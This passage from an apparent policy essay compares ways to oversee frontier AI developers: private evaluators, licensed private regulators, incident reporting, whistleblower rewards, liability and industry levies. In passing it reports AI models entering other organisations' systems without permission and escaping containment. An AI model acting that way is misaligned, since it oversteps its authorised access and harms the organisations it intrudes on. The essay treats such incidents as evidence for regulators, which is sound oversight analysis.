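The candidates discussed for its scientific adviser show how few specialists there are. According to 李, they included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though the organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list. Barnes and Christiano have both worked at OpenAI. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies, but it has used free computing credits from them and depends on them for access to unreleased models. Such access can give a company influence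 over an evaluator even without funding, though none of this is evidence of bias.

### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes giving private organisations more power than auditors have. Under this scheme, the government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Every AI company must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which writes and enforces detailed rules. The regulators compete for customers, which gives them a reason to invent cheaper and better methods. The government monitors the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short. California's new criteria for independent verification organisations are a cautious step in this direction.

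Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write the rules, while self-regulation lacks democratic legitimacy. Under their scheme, the government sets goals for private regulators. It no longer needs to understand each model, but it still has to judge whether regulators that know more than it does are achieving those goals.

It is hard for a government to check whether a private regulator is meeting its target when the goal is to prevent rare disasters. Suppose the government will tolerate one catastrophe per 1,000 company-years, and a private regulator has five customers. A regulator that exactly met this target would see one catastrophe every 200 years on average. Even one that was ten times worse would have about a 61 per cent chance of seeing none in a decade. The government would need to measure more frequent signs of trouble, such as how often AI agents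 enter systems without permission.

Letting companies choose their regulator can also reward leniency. The Office of Thrift Supervision, an American banking agency, depended on fees from the institutions it supervised, which could switch regulators. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to it in 2007. Washington Mutual, which provided more than a tenth of the agency's income, failed in 2008, and Congress voted to abolish the agency two years later. Many American banks with other regulators failed too, so competition between regulators was not the only cause of the failures. But it gave officials a reason to avoid offending their largest customers, and licensed AI regulators with only a handful of possible customers would have a stronger reason to do the same.

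### Private expertise without private choice

The table compares the schemes with the Gujarat reform. Some of the AI entries describe the most likely arrangement, because the organisers have not settled the details.

| | Who chooses | Who pays | Access | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gujarat's new rules** | An outsider, by lot | A central fund | Site visits and measurements | The state regulator |
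| **White House accord** | The company | The company | Not defined | The company's board |
| **Embedded evaluators** | The company can veto | The company or donors | Close to that of internal risk teams | The company, and the public once it reads the findings |
| **Standards Authority** | The company, from a certified list | Probably the companies | Standards not yet written | Powers not announced |
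| **Licensed regulators** | The company, from a licensed list | The company | Set by the licence | The private regulator and the government |

Defenders of these schemes can reasonably reply that no public body could do the work soon. Some people planning the Standards Authority doubt that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, has the resources to keep up. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, so a thorough audit would take many scarce specialists. If governments relied only on their own employees, they might get no independent examination for years.

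But this argument supports using private experts, not letting companies choose them. Gujarat kept its private auditors rather than hiring public inspectors, and changed who assigned, paid and checked them. A government could similarly keep a list of qualified AI evaluators, collect the fees from developers and assign the work, with evaluators sending their reports to a regulator and the company at the same time. The office running this would need administrators and a few specialists, far fewer people than it would take to examine every model.

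With only a few qualified evaluators, each would still meet the same developers repeatedly and might hope to work for them. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an auditor certainly would in AI. They also warn that back-checkers may begin to collude with auditors over time, which is more likely in a field where everyone knows one another.

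### Checks that need less expertise

A regulator can learn from events without understanding the technology that caused them. An official needs no training in machine learning to see why it matters that a model entered another organisation's system without permission. Anthropic had disclosed four such cases by September 2026, as Mascellino notes, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. Such reports could also help the regulator check auditors. If an auditor approves a company's containment in May and a model gets out in July, the incident gives the regulator something like a back-check on the auditor, although a sound system can also fail through bad luck.

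A developer that reports few incidents may have had few or may be hiding some. Reports from victims can help tell these apart. Suppose organisations that AI agents have attacked report 20 incidents to the regulator, and the developer has separately reported 15 of them. The developer then seems to report about three-quarters of its incidents, so if it has reported 60 in all, the estimated total is about 80. This assumes that developers are no more likely to report incidents that victims notice than other incidents. They probably are, because hiding those is riskier, so the true total is probably higher than 80.

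The regulator depends on employees to report incidents that stay inside the company. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases that outsiders or staff exposed, employees revealed 17 per cent, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, employees revealed 41 per cent. This suggests rewards help, although health care may differ in other ways. SB 53 protects some AI employees from retaliation but doesn't offer them a reward. An employee can also explain to an official why a finding matters, so the official needs less expertise.

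In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation and concluded that liability has the advantage where firms know much more about a risk than regulators do. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to use its own knowledge to find the best precautions, even if no official could name them. Shavell also found that liability works badly when a firm cannot pay for the harm or is likely to escape a lawsuit.

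Both problems could arise with frontier AI. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion. It would refuse a $1 billion precaution that removed the risk, although the public's expected net gain would be $4 billion. Compulsory insurance would make an insurer liable for more of the damage and so give it a reason to inspect the company. But the insurer would find the risk as hard to assess as an auditor does. Liability is therefore more useful for moderate harms with an identifiable cause than for catastrophes, where regulators may have to rely more on minimum rules beneath the goal.

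Governments can also charge developers for building up public expertise, as the HSE charges offshore operators. American nuclear operators pay most of their regulator's budget. If five developers each earned $20 billion a year from AI, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $100 million. That would pay for 250 specialists at $400,000 each, including overheads, or about twice the whole staff of the EU's AI Office in 2025. The law should fix the levy in advance and prevent companies from choosing another regulator, so that officials do not risk their budget by refusing a safety case.
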